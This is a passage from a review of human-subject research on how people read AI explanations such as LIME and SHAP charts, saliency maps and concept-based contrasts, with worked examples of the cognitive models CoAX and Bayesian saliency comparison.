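Twenty undergraduates predicted which of two types an AI would assign to each of 20 cases. In the examples that Bin Rawshan and colleagues quote, the cases are wines with five features: vinegar taint, sulphur dioxide, pH, sulphates and alcohol. For each case, the students made a prediction, made another with a chart if their condition included one, and then saw the right answer. One kind of chart showed signed attributions, with each bar coloured by the type its feature pushed towards. The other showed importance in a narrower sense than usual, because the researchers kept only the weights that supported the AI's output and set the rest to zero. Its bars had a length but no direction.

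The students used four strategies:

| Strategy | What the reader does | Example from a student |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive features | Settles on a few features for every case and ignores the others | Watched vinegar taint and nothing else |
| Salient features | Looks at the longest bars in this case and recalls cases with similar values for those features | Alcohol and sulphates had the longest bars, and an earlier wine with similar values was Type 2 |
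| Attribution sum | Decides which way each bar pushes and adds them up | High sulphates pointed to Type 2, but the other bars together outweighed them |
| Importance categorisation | Treats the lengths of the bars as if they were measurements of the wine | If vinegar taint has a longer bar than alcohol, the wine is Type 1 |

The fourth strategy is a mistake because it ignores the wine itself. High and low vinegar taint may both matter a lot, with opposite effects, and the bar for vinegar taint is then the same length for both types.

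Every student who saw signed attributions added them up, or at least compared the largest bars or counted the bars of each colour. The students who saw importance charts used all four strategies between them. One student tried to use the importance scores, found that the predictions were still sometimes wrong, and went back to watching a few features.

### A model of the reader

CoAX, the cognitive model, builds on instance-based learning, a theory that people decide by recalling similar cases from the past. The similarity between a new case x and a remembered case x′ is

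S(x, x′) = exp(−α · d(x, x′) + A), where A = −λ ln Δt

Here d is the distance between the two cases' feature values, and α controls how fast similarity falls with distance. A represents memory decay, and Δt is the time since the person saw the case. Bin Rawshan and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for everyone, following earlier work on memory, so a case counts in proportion to 1/√Δt. If A drops below a threshold, the simulated reader has forgotten the case. The probability of answering "Type 2" is the total similarity of the remembered Type 2 cases divided by that of all remembered cases.

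Each strategy changes what goes into this calculation. A reader who relies on sensitive features compares only the k features that best separate the two types in memory, ranked by

t = |μ₁ − μ₂| / √(s₁²/N₁ + s₂²/N₂)

where μ, s and N are the average, standard deviation and number of remembered cases of each type. A reader who relies on salient features compares the k features with the longest bars, and d is the average squared difference between their values. Importance categorisation works like the first strategy, but with bar lengths in place of the wine's values.

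For the attribution sum, the simulated reader recalls which type each feature's value usually goes with and holds a weighted vote:

P(Type 2) = σ(ζ · Σ aᵣ yᵣ)

The importance of feature r is aᵣ, and yᵣ is +1 if the reader associates its value with Type 2 and −1 for Type 1. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns the total into a probability, and ζ determines how decisive the reader is. A chart of signed attributions already shows the directions, so the reader only has to add the attributions.

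In an invented example, a reader remembers two wines and sees a third with an importance chart. All values run from 0 to 1.

| | Alcohol | Sulphates | Vinegar taint | AI's output | Time since seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Type 2 | 2 |
| Wine B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | Type 1 | 1 |
| New wine | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | ? | – |
| Importance for the new wine | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | – | – |

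Suppose the reader matches cases on the two longest bars, alcohol and sulphates. The distance to wine A is (0² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.02, and the distance to wine B is (0.3² + 0²)/2 = 0.045. With α = 30, near the average for real participants who used this strategy, the similarities are e⁻⁰·⁶/√2 ≈ 0.39 for A and e⁻¹·³⁵ ≈ 0.26 for B. The probability of answering "Type 2" is 0.39/(0.39 + 0.26), or 60%. The probability would be 68% if both memories were equally fresh.

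A reader who adds up the bars reaches the opposite answer. The new wine's alcohol matches wine A, which suggests Type 2, but its sulphates and vinegar taint match wine B, which suggests Type 1. The vote is 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.2 = −0.1. With ζ = 2.8, again about average, the probability of answering "Type 2" is 43%.

This reader could have done better by knowing how the researchers made the chart. They removed every weight that counted against the AI's output, so all the remaining bars count towards the same type. Someone who was sure of one bar's direction would have the answer without adding anything up. However, the tutorial described the bars only as levels of importance.

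### The test with 335 people

Bin Rawshan and colleagues then tested 335 people recruited online, after excluding another 165 who failed questions about how to read the display. The results may therefore overstate how well ordinary users would do. Each participant worked with one of three datasets (wines, personal incomes or types of forest) and saw attributions, importance scores or no explanations. The weights came from LIME for wines and incomes, and from SHAP for forests. Participants practised on ten cases with feedback, then predicted the AI's output for 18 test cases with the chart and 18 without it. They did all of this twice. The table gives the share of correct predictions.

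| Explanations in practice | Chart during the test | Incomes | Forests | Wines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions | Yes | 85.8% | 94.7% | 83.8% |
| Importance | Yes | 80.1% | 61.7% | 65.4% |
| Attributions | No | 79.7% | 56.6% | 66.7% |
| Importance | No | 73.7% | 58.6% | 69.1% |
| None | No | 68.4% | 58.0% | 61.3% |

The high scores in the first row mostly reflect people's ability to add up a chart's signed bars, because the sum nearly reveals the AI's output. Hase and Bansal designed their experiment to avoid this problem. When people could no longer see the chart, accuracy on forests fell from 95% to 57%, no better than for people who had never seen an explanation.

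Bin Rawshan and colleagues report that, as a general trend, practising with either kind of explanation significantly improved predictions made without the chart. Their detailed comparisons support this in only one of six cases, importance scores for wines.

These participants did not think aloud, so the researchers inferred each person's strategy by finding which version of CoAX best matched their 18 answers in a test session. For everyone who could see signed attributions, the best match was the version that sums attributions. When the attributions were hidden, that version was the best match for only 32 to 65% of participants, depending on the dataset. The version based on sensitive features best matched the rest.

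People who saw importance charts were split among all four strategies, as in the first study. Between 37 and 39% matched the attribution sum, 18 to 37% salient features and 3 to 7% importance categorisation. The remaining 22 to 35% matched sensitive features, meaning they answered as if they had not seen the importance scores. Across the whole experiment, random choice was the best match for 14.2% of participants.

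Among people with importance charts, those who matched the sum of the attributions predicted the AI best. They supplied the missing signs themselves, so their result fits the view that the lack of signs caused much of the difficulty. But the researchers did not assign the strategies, so more attentive people may have been more likely to add the attributions.

### How well does CoAX fit?

Bin Rawshan and colleagues compared CoAX with three ordinary machine-learning models: a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour method and a small neural network. Each learned from the same ten practice cases as the participant. The first measure of fit, the negative log-likelihood, is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the answers the person actually chose. Guessing scores 0.69. The second, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), also penalises a model for each setting that researchers tune to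 the person. For 18 answers it is

BIC = 36 · (negative log-likelihood) + p · ln 18

where p is the number of such settings. Lower is again better.

| Condition | Likelihood score, CoAX | Likelihood score, best baseline | BIC, CoAX | BIC, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.47 | 0.58 | 26.0 | 26.7 |
| Importance | 0.38 | 0.59 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| Attributions | 0.31 | 0.43 | 25.7 | 21.3 |

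CoAX has the best likelihood score in every condition. Its score of 0.31 for attributions means it gave people's actual answers a probability of about 73%, compared with 65% for the neural network. In the attribution condition, however, its BIC is clearly worse than those of the neural network (21.3) and the nearest-neighbour method (22.3), although the researchers mark CoAX as the best fit there. Adding up bars is such a simple rule that CoAX's extra settings don't improve the fit enough to offset BIC's penalty for them.

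A coin toss has no settings to tune, so its BIC score is 36 × 0.69, or about 25.0. CoAX's average score is slightly worse in all three conditions. The scores varied a lot between people, so CoAX may describe some readers well, but 18 answers are very few for identifying a strategy and several settings.

CoAX does better with group averages. The accuracy of its virtual participants differed from that of real people by about three percentage points on average over the 15 combinations in the accuracy table. All five of its accuracy figures for incomes were too low, perhaps because real people already know something about who earns more. Some agreement was to be expected, because the virtual participants used the mix of strategies and the settings that the researchers had inferred from the real ones.

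The study tested laypeople on a single task, predicting the AI's output, using tables with five features. Bin Rawshan and colleagues say that experts or people with other goals may reason differently, and that CoAX does not represent trust, satisfaction or answers to counterfactual questions.

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) extends the same team's approach with a second model, CoXAM, which covers counterfactual questions as well as prediction, and global explanations in the form of weights or decision trees. CoXAM also selects its own strategy by weighing the chance of a correct answer against the time the strategy takes. In a test with 340 people, weights helped most with the wine data, where features had roughly linear effects, and rules helped most with the mushroom data, where the effects were not linear. People found rules harder to recall than weights. CoXAM reproduced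 most of these results and fitted people's answers better than the baselines on both likelihood and BIC.

### Comparing a saliency map with one's own

In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) propose that people interpret a saliency map by comparing it with the one they would have drawn themselves. People start by expecting the AI to classify a photo as they would. They then imagine which regions they would point to for each possible answer, and shift their guess about the AI's answer towards the one whose imagined map looks most like the real one.

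Yang and colleagues express this with Bayes' rule. For an image x, a map e and a class c, the viewer's belief after seeing the map is proportional to

P(c | x) · exp(λ · sim(e, e_c))

P(c | x) is the belief without the map, e_c is the map that people would draw for class c, and sim is 1 for maps with the same pattern and 0 for maps that do not overlap. The constant λ, which is unrelated to the memory decay in CoAX, sets how strongly similarity affects belief.

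Suppose a photo contains a quill and a toaster, and a viewer thinks there is a 30% chance that the AI's answer is "quill". The AI's map has a similarity of 0.8 to the map people draw for the quill and 0.3 to the one for the toaster. If λ is 4, the odds of "quill" rise by a factor of e^(4 × 0.5), or about 7.4, from 0.43 to 3.2. The viewer now gives "quill" a probability of 76%.

To test the theory, Yang and colleagues showed people 89 photos and asked which of two labels a neural network had chosen. The network was wrong about 59 of them. One group of 41 saw only the photos, and another group of 46 also saw saliency maps. Other participants supplied the imagined maps by outlining the regions that mattered for each label.

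When people predicted the network's label for a photo without a map, they chose the true label 73% of the time, as they would if they expected the network to label photos as they did. Maps made their predictions about 14 percentage points more accurate for photos the network got wrong, and about 3 points less accurate for photos it got right. People did worse with the map on 33 of the 89 photos.

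The theory's predictions for individual photos correlated strongly with people's answers (ρ = 0.86), partly because the formula uses the first group's answers as its starting point. Yang and colleagues got better evidence by setting λ using 88 photos and predicting the remaining one, for each photo in turn. The full formula did significantly better than the starting beliefs alone. It also outperformed a version that measured the difference between maps pixel by pixel, and another in which greater similarity did not always strengthen belief.

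This account explains why, in Colin and colleagues' experiment, maps did not help people work out how a network told two kinds of fox apart. People would presumably outline the head for either kind, so a map that highlights the head is equally similar to both of the maps they imagine. The exponentials then cancel, and people's beliefs do not change.

The formula works less well for the network that recognised wolves by the snow. Someone asked to outline a wolf would probably outline the animal, so a map of the snow resembles neither the imagined wolf nor the imagined husky. Yet people learned the rule after several photos, and the formula can't account for this because it treats each photo separately.

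### What people already believe about the task

Yang and colleagues' viewers rely on knowing what a quill looks like. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue that an explanation cannot help people make better decisions unless they already have such knowledge. The researchers call this knowledge intuition and distinguish between relevance (which features should matter) and mechanism (how those features should affect the answer).

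Their argument starts from the fact that methods such as LIME compute explanations from the model alone. An explanation can therefore help someone predict the model's output, but contains no further information about the truth. Imagine an alien who knows no human language and sees that a model files an article under "sports" because of the word "basketball". The alien can learn that the model links the two, but it can't tell whether the article really is about sports, so the best it can do is accept the model's answer. A human reader can notice that a highlighted word has nothing to do with sports and reject the answer.

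Chen and colleagues tested this with 242 people, who judged whether eight invented individuals earned more than $50,000. Each profile gave only an age and a level of education, plus a prediction and a highlight on one of the two features. The researchers used no real model, so they could choose every combination. For 106 participants, they replaced the feature names with "A" and "B" to remove any intuition about the features.

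The 106 people who did not see the real feature names agreed with 70.6% of the predictions, compared with 54.3% for those who did. Half of the predictions contradicted common sense, for example by giving a young person a low income because they had a master's degree. People who saw the real names had a reason to reject those predictions, so the design would lead them to agree about 50% of the time.

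The cleaner test involves the 70 participants who said that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. They accepted a high-income prediction for a young person with a master's degree 90.7% of the time when the explanation highlighted education, and 83.6% when it highlighted age (these figures include the matching case of an older person with little schooling and a low predicted income). The predictions were identical, so the 7-point difference must come from the explanation. Agreement depended much more on the prediction than on the explanation, falling to 25% or less when the prediction went against participants' intuition.

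*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance...* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), another think-aloud study, shows how LIME's weights interact with such intuitions. Its 26 participants, most of them experienced with machine learning, judged incomes or guessed professions from short biographies. They first decided alone, and later saw the same cases with the AI's prediction and either LIME's weights or two similar training examples with their true answers.

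Participants overrode the AI when they felt strongly about the answer, disagreed with the reasons shown, or saw signs that the prediction was unreliable. One participant who knew that truck drivers can earn good money dismissed a prediction of low income. Participants without a strong feeling about the answer searched the weights for something to object to and usually accepted the prediction if they found nothing.

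LIME's highlights could also replace people's own judgement. One participant described scanning the coloured words instead of reading the biography. In 31 cases, participants were right on their own but then saw a wrong AI prediction with LIME's weights. They switched to the wrong answer in 18 of these cases, including four where they had disagreed with the explanation. When the AI's prediction came with similar examples instead, participants switched in 14 of 38 such cases.

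People using LIME were 60.6% accurate for incomes and 64.4% for biographies, not significantly different from the 61.1% and 60.0% people achieved alone. With examples, accuracy was about 71% for both. Chen and colleagues consider these figures exploratory because the sample was small. Participants had also seen every case before, although many did not recognise them.

### Misalignment and its remedies

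In *Harnessing Explanations to Bridge AI and Humans*, Lai, Carton and Tan (2020) reviewed experiments in which explanations had failed to improve decisions and diagnosed "a fundamental misalignment between AI explanations and human mental models", the problem that all these studies describe. A model may learn patterns that people have no intuitions about, or patterns that contradict their intuitions.

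Lai and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to change the user's mental model, for example with tutorials on the model's less obvious patterns or tools that let people edit an input and watch the prediction change. The other is to change the explanation by studying how people justify their own decisions, or by replacing feature weights with examples or sentences.

For the general problem, Lai and colleagues cite *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), which studied people's mental models of when an AI makes mistakes. Its experiments included no explanations. Workers in an online game saw objects on an assembly line and decided whether to accept the verdict of an AI called Marvin, which might fail, for instance, on every small circle. Accepting a correct verdict earned them 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost them 16, and declining cost nothing.

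Workers gradually learned such patterns from feedback. One first avoided small red circles, then small blue ones, and took about 45 rounds to realise that colour did not matter. People earned less when Marvin's mistakes involved two combinations of features instead of one, and when the objects had more features. If Marvin also made occasional mistakes outside the pattern, people hardly improved. As a third remedy, Bansal and colleagues therefore recommend changing the AI so that its errors follow simple, consistent rules, even if that makes it slightly less accurate.

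### Do these accounts predict failures?

"Misalignment" by itself predicts very little. Lai and colleagues offer no way to measure it before an experiment, so any explanation can be labeled aligned or misaligned afterward, depending on whether it succeeded. The diagnosis is mainly useful for suggesting what to try next.

Chen and colleagues' theory of intuition implies that if people know nothing about a task, the content of an explanation should not help them decide better than the model's prediction alone. The earlier results on fake hotel reviews, which people are bad at spotting, roughly fit this, since random highlights produced most of the improvement that heat maps based on the model did. In the experiment with invented profiles, the effect also went in the direction the researchers had predicted, though the theory could not be used to predict its size.

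Yang and colleagues come closest to real prediction. They preregistered their hypotheses, and their formula predicts which individual maps will mislead people. However, it needs human drawings for every image, so a developer who used it to avoid a user study would still have to run a study to collect the drawings.

CoAX mostly describes answers that people have already given, because the researchers chose each person's strategy after seeing their answers. It does not predict who will add up the bars and who will ignore them. Its strategies came from students in a laboratory but also matched many people online, which suggests that they are not specific to one group.

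Bin Rawshan and colleagues have also used CoAX to simulate experiments that nobody has run, and they present the results as hypotheses. In one, they varied the number of features from one to nine. As features were added, virtual participants with no chart predicted the AI less well, while those with signed attributions predicted it better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiment on apartment prices gives some reason to doubt that improvement, since people who could see a model's weights predicted it best when it had only two features. But those participants had to estimate a price and multiply weights by values, which is harder than comparing coloured bars. A test of CoAX's prediction would have to use the same charts and task as the simulation.

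## Can explanations be fitted to the way people explain things to each other?

Lai, Carton and Tan proposed studying how people justify their own decisions as one remedy for misaligned explanations. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) had already collected much of the relevant research, drawing on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller complained that most designers of explainable AI relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. The experts who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge what will help a layperson.

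### What people expect from an explanation

People usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. Miller illustrates this with an imaginary program that identifies small animals using a table of their features. A bee has six legs, a stinger and four wings, a fly has six legs, no stinger and two wings, and a spider has eight legs and neither a stinger nor wings. Someone who asks why the program labelled a picture "bee" and not "fly" needs to know about the stinger and the wings. The number of legs matters only if the alternative was a spider.

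People also expect an explanation to give one or two causes rather than all of them. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a fatal car accident, which may have dozens of causes. People favour unusual causes, so they are more likely to mention an unexpected lane change than the car's speed of 75 miles per hour on a highway. They also favour causes that someone could have controlled, such as the driver being drunk.

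Miller adds that causes satisfy people more than probabilities do. In an invented dialogue, a user asks how the program knows that spiders have eight legs, and learns that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled "spider". Miller's review suggests that people find such a pattern unsatisfying unless they also hear what causes it. Lastly, explaining is a social activity in which speakers choose what to say according to what they think the listener believes, and the listener can ask further questions.

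A LIME bar chart meets these expectations only in part.

| What people expect | What a LIME chart provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A contrast with an alternative | Evidence for and against one class | The alternative the reader has in mind |
| One or two well-chosen causes | A short list | Any preference for causes that are unusual, relevant or changeable |
| Causes, not only statistics | The features that moved the score | The reason those features go with the class |
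| An answer suited to the listener | The same chart for everyone | What the reader already believes, and answers to further questions |

If there are only two classes, the chart is already contrastive, since evidence for "flu" is evidence against "not flu". With more classes it can mislead. Suppose that the flu classifier can also answer "cold" or "hay fever", and that LIME gives these weights for one patient:

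| Feature | Weight for "flu" | Weight for "cold" | "Flu" minus "cold" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneezing | +0.4 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| Headache | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| No fatigue | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.2 |

Sneezing has the longest bar in the chart for flu, but only the headache is a reason to prefer flu to a cold. Subtracting the weights for a cold from those for flu is valid if LIME uses the same altered patients and the same features for both classes, because fitting the difference between the two scores by least squares would then give exactly the same result. A contrastive chart would therefore need no extra queries to the classifier.

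### Highlighting the words that people consider relevant

Lai and colleagues changed which of LIME's words stand out. They trained a language model on only 200 film reviews so that it would make mistakes (its accuracy was 85.2%), and LIME highlighted the ten most influential words in each review. People then marked the words they considered relevant in ten sample reviews. A small logistic regression, trained on about 100 of these judgements, predicted which words in other reviews a person would find relevant. The display greyed out the LIME words not predicted to be relevant, such as "this" and "movie".

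In the first experiment, 118 people judged 20 reviews with the AI's help, and the AI was wrong about half of them. One group saw LIME's ordinary highlights. The other two groups saw highlights fitted to answers they had given earlier, one group by criticising LIME's choice of words and the other by picking words freely. Fitting the highlights did not significantly change accuracy. People who picked freely named only 11 different words on average, mostly positive ones, so their displays often greyed out useful words such as "best". Both groups with fitted highlights still rated the AI as more useful than the control group did, although they found the study more mentally demanding.

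The second experiment, with 161 new people, spared users this work by fitting the highlights to the majority opinion of earlier participants. It also gave some participants a random selection of reviews, with these results:

| Random reviews | LIME's highlights | Irrelevant words greyed out |
|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 44.4% | 31.5% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.6% | 95.1% |

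(The last row follows from the other two, because the AI was again wrong on half of the reviews.) Both improvements are statistically significant, and nearly all of the gain comes from people rejecting bad advice. If the AI had been wrong only 15% of the time, as in its own test, and people had behaved the same way, their accuracy would have risen by about 3 points instead of 7.

The result is less reliable than it looks in the table. When other participants judged the same 20 reviews as in the first experiment, greying out words again did not help them. Lai and colleagues attribute this to the selection of reviews, two of which caused a large share of the mistakes. Also, no group worked without highlights. Judging film reviews is easy for most people, so greying out words may only have undone some harm that LIME's highlights had caused.

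### When agreement hides the model

The greyed-out words had influenced the prediction just as much as LIME's weights indicated. In one example, the AI classified a review praising a singer as negative, and LIME's highlights for "negative" included "this" and "to". Greying out those words gave readers less reason to accept the AI's mistake, but it also made it harder for them to see how the AI had made it.

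This matters more when users need to see the irrelevant feature. Suppose LIME gives the patient ID a weight of +0.5 towards flu and sneezing only +0.1. Doctors would call the ID irrelevant to a diagnosis, so a display fitted to their opinions would grey out the ID but not sneezing. They would then see a sensible reason for the prediction and might trust a classifier they should reject.

Lai and colleagues acknowledge that selecting features can make an explanation less faithful to the model. They greyed words out because deleting them would lose more information, and they suggest that designers keep the original explanation and add highlights to it when faithfulness is critical. They also recommend different selections for different purposes. Someone looking for faults in a model should see the features that people find abnormal, which would put the patient ID at the top. A rejected loan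 applicant should see the features that are easiest to change. But a doctor who uses the flu classifier for advice may not know that it has a fault to look for.

The ratings in these experiments would not reveal the problem. In the second experiment, people who saw the selective highlights felt that they understood the AI better, but Lai and colleagues did not ask them to predict its output. The improvement in decisions doesn't show better understanding either, because it could come from the panel's opinions about words, which contain knowledge of film reviews that the AI lacked. Lai and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method would work with a panel that knows little about the task.

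### Fitting an explanation into memory

Selection can also keep an explanation short enough to remember. The usual way is to limit the number of features, as LIME does. *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) instead estimates how much effort a chart takes to read. It starts from a generalised additive model of house prices, which has one curve per feature, then smooths some curves, turns others into single weights drawn as bars, and drops the least useful features.

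To measure the effort, they cut each curve into pieces wherever it changes direction, so a curve with three turning points has four pieces. They then timed 305 people who were memorising 27 different layouts, and arrived at this formula:

log(reading time) = 0.039·C + 0.071·S + 0.048·B + other terms

C is the number of pieces of curve, S is the number of charts that contain a straight line, and B is the number of bars. By this formula, showing a straight-line relationship as a bar takes less effort than giving it its own chart.

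However, the formula gives weak support for counting pieces. When Abdul and colleagues first estimated the effects of curves and pieces separately, each extra curve lengthened the reading time, but each extra piece shortened it, with a weight of −0.073. Pieces got a positive weight only when the researchers assumed a fixed number per curve. So the data suggest that more curves take longer to read, but not that a curve with more pieces does.

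In the main experiment, people studied one of three explanations and then drew its charts from memory. They read the mixed version about as fast as a plain chart of weights and recalled it as well. The full set of curves took longer to read and was harder to remember. But when people could look at the explanation again and had to work out how much a change in one feature would alter the price, they were most accurate with the full set of curves and least accurate with the plain weights. They could read both prices off a curve, but with a weight they had to multiply, which several participants found difficult. The plain chart of weights is the closest of the three to LIME's output, so keeping an explanation that brief seems to make "what if?" questions harder to answer.

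Bo, Hao and Lim (2024), in *Incremental XAI*, present explanations as a teacher might, with a general rule first and exceptions afterwards. To explain house prices, they multiply the value of each feature by a factor. In their example, the factor for living area is $95,000 per thousand square feet in a typical house. For houses of 2,500 square feet or more, the display adds $120,000 to that factor, making it $215,000. Living area therefore contributes $190,000 to the price of a 2,000-square-foot house and $645,000 to the price of a 3,000-square-foot house.

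The method chooses the factors by minimising

Σ (ỹ − ŷ)² + λ Σ |Δw|

where ŷ is the AI's price for a house, ỹ is the price that the explanation implies, and Δw is the change to a factor for large houses. A larger λ pushes more of the changes to zero, so that there is less to learn but the fit is worse. On average, the explanation missed the AI's price by $53,800. A single set of factors for all houses missed by $68,400, two unrelated sets by $48,500, and LIME, which calculates new factors for every house, by only $32,400.

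The researchers then tested the four versions on 160 people. For each of 30 houses, participants estimated the AI's price without help, estimated it again with the explanation, and then saw the answer. With the explanation, people who had a single set of factors were off by $145,100 on average, compared with $66,000 for the other three groups combined. This part of the test was easy because people could copy the explanation's own estimate of the price from the display.

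The estimates people made without help show what they had learned. LIME's group did about as well overall as the groups with two sets or with a rule and exceptions, but clearly worse on large houses. Bo and colleagues report a gap of about $105,000, although the group averages printed beside that figure imply a larger one. LIME's weights for one house were evidently a poor guide to unusual houses, even though they matched the AI most closely on each individual house.

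Stating the differences as exceptions did not significantly improve predictions or recall compared with giving two unrelated sets of factors. It reduced the time people took to 47 seconds per house, compared with 56 for the groups given unrelated sets or LIME. As in several earlier experiments, ratings were uninformative, because people found all four versions about equally helpful.

Both research teams tested unusually capable readers. Only 398 of the 1,858 people who tried Abdul and colleagues' main experiment passed its chart-reading test, and 336 people failed Bo and colleagues' screening, more than twice as many as passed. Abdul and colleagues conclude that most laypeople are not skilled enough to interpret such explanations effectively.

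### Choosing a contrast for each user

A human explainer would also adapt to the listener. *CX-ToM* (Akula, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tries to build this into explanations of an image classifier. Its explanations are contrastive and use named visual features instead of pixels. For example, to explain why a network classified a picture as a goat and not a sheep, the system reports that the picture shows a beard and horns but no wool. It finds the smallest set of features that would change the classification if added or removed.

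The network could give many other answers, so the system also has to choose which one to contrast with the network's actual answer. Suppose the network has identified a woman in a photo. Users who know that it recognises people well, but doubt that it can tell women from men, should see the contrast with "man". Users who doubt that it can recognise people at all would learn more from the contrast with "deer". The system learned to choose by trial and error in conversations with 15 people. After each explanation, it asked the person a question about the network and counted a correct answer as a success. This goal is safer than seeking the user's agreement, because it rewards explanations that correct false beliefs.

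In the test, people studied 25 images with the network's answers and one kind of explanation, then predicted its answers for eight new images without help. These are the results for people without a background in computer vision, with 12 in each group:

| Explanation | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 21.4% |
| SHAP | 40.9% |
| LIME | 46.1% |
| Named features without a contrast (TCAV) | 49.7% |
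| Contrasts in pixels (two methods) | 50.9% and 51.0% |
| Contrasts in named features | 69.1% |
| The same, chosen to suit the user | 72.1% |

Combining contrasts with named features worked much better than using either alone, and better than LIME. Choosing the contrast to suit the user added only 3 points, or about three more correct answers from a group of 12 people with eight images each. People who knew computer vision showed a similar pattern, with 42.1% for LIME, 70.5% for contrasts in named features and 74.5% when the system chose the contrast, but those groups had only five members each.

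Akula and colleagues had also removed unclear features and explanations by hand, because they had no automatic way to filter them. The comparison with LIME is therefore partly between checked explanations and unchecked ones. The system also mostly learns which contrasts tend to help people with which images, and does not model a person's beliefs in any detail.

### Letting a language model describe the chart

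An easier way to make a chart more like a human explanation is to add a few paragraphs of text. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol pictures of seven charts, along with background on each model. One chart came from LIME and showed the reasons for a heart-attack prediction. The others included SHAP charts and a heat map of a circuit board. The text generated for each chart covered the AI's purpose, the type of chart, how to read it and what it showed in this case, then added an example or analogy and a practical conclusion.

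Each of 128 people saw all seven charts with the text and without it. After each chart, they rated two statements from 1 to 5:

| Rating | Chart alone | Chart and text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding of how the model works | 3.61 | 3.96 | +0.35 |
| Perceived trust in the model's prediction | 3.76 | 4.01 | +0.26 |

Both differences were statistically significant and appeared in all seven scenarios. They were largest for people with the least experience of such charts. Higher perceived understanding statistically accounted for 0.24 of the 0.26-point increase in trust. But the same people gave both ratings, and the researchers did not vary understanding separately, so the analysis does not establish that one caused the other.

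Neither rating measures whether people understood the model, and Truss and colleagues say their design does not measure mental models objectively. In earlier experiments, people often felt they understood a model whose output they could not predict. Fluent text could add to this false sense of understanding, since readers may find it easier to follow without learning when the model fails.

The texts also added information that was not in the charts. The language model had instructions to present the chart as a tool for supporting decisions and to mention relevant improvements in accuracy. In the circuit board text, readers learned that such heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. People who saw only the heat map did not get this information, which is a good reason to trust the system but does not help them understand the picture. A fairer comparison would give both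 groups the same background and vary only the description of the chart.

Narration can also add errors. LIME's weights may misrepresent the model, and the text may then misrepresent the weights. While developing their instructions, Truss and colleagues judged the texts qualitatively and preferred a version that resembled explanations written by experts. Resembling expert writing is a weaker test than checking each statement against the chart to see whether every feature has the right sign, size and rank, and whether the text adds reasons that aren't in the chart. For example, a language model might add that "problems" counts towards a positive review because satisfied customers write "no problems". This is plausible, but LIME's chart contains no evidence for it, and readers could not tell that it was a guess rather than a finding about the classifier.

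According to Truss and colleagues, earlier human evaluations of such texts covered explanation quality, ease of use or summary accuracy. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether people can use a summary. Researchers could find out with the prediction tests they have applied to LIME, by showing one group the chart and another group the chart with its description.

### What do users ask for?

Each of these designs assumes that someone knows what the audience needs. Abba Omar, Nahar and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers know this in *Beyond Accuracy, SHAP, and Anchors*. Their 124 participants were taking a graduate course on building machine-learning software and had attended lectures and a lab on methods such as LIME and Anchors. They were asked to design explanations for a phone app that screens people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Nurses or volunteers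 would use the app in mobile clinics and patients' homes.

The researchers also varied the instructions. Some participants received a short policy on transparency, and others received a long one that required language at an eighth-grade reading level and evidence that the explanations worked. Some versions of the policy gave the purpose as preserving people's dignity, some gave it as helping people work with the AI, and some gave no purpose.

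Most participants handled the software well, but they did not adapt the explanations to the physicians, nurses and patients they had named as users. Abba Omar and colleagues judged most of the explanations ineffective and largely incomprehensible to people without technical training. The stated purpose made very little difference. The long policy led some participants to include more information, but generally did not improve the explanations. Telling developers to write for laypeople was not enough. However, the researchers assessed the quality themselves, and the participants were students. Professionals with access to real patients might do better.

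The same paper reports that many end users tell researchers they do not want technical detail, which they expect not to understand. They would rather know that a model is involved, what data it uses and whether an independent party has checked it. A chart of feature weights includes none of this except the names of a few inputs.

Clinicians have different priorities. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians cared more about what to do with an output and how it fitted into their work, and their needs varied with their role and the clinical situation. With eight people in each group and no patients, the study can't show how common these views are. But it suggests that a doctor who gets a flu prediction may first want to know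 whether to order a test or start treatment. LIME's weights don't provide that information, however well a designer selects or words them.

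## Do explanations in concepts serve people better than saliency maps?

Designers can also change the units of an explanation. Saliency maps score pixels or patches, while people describe a picture by its objects, their parts and properties such as colour. Concept-level explanations use these terms. An early example was Akula and colleagues' system, which explained a picture through features such as horns and wool and beat LIME in a small test.

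The argument for concepts is that a saliency map shows where in an image the evidence lies but not what the evidence is. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) examined a network that mistook a photo of basketball for volleyball. Heat maps for the two labels did not explain the confusion, but breaking each label's score down into concepts showed that a ball, jerseys, a sports shirt and limbs had counted towards both sports. In Colin and colleagues' experiment, highlighting a fox's ear likewise did not tell people whether its shape or its colour mattered.

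Researchers have tried to produce concept-level explanations by looking for concepts inside an existing network, by building networks that must predict through concepts, and by running LIME on concepts instead of superpixels.

### Concept activation vectors

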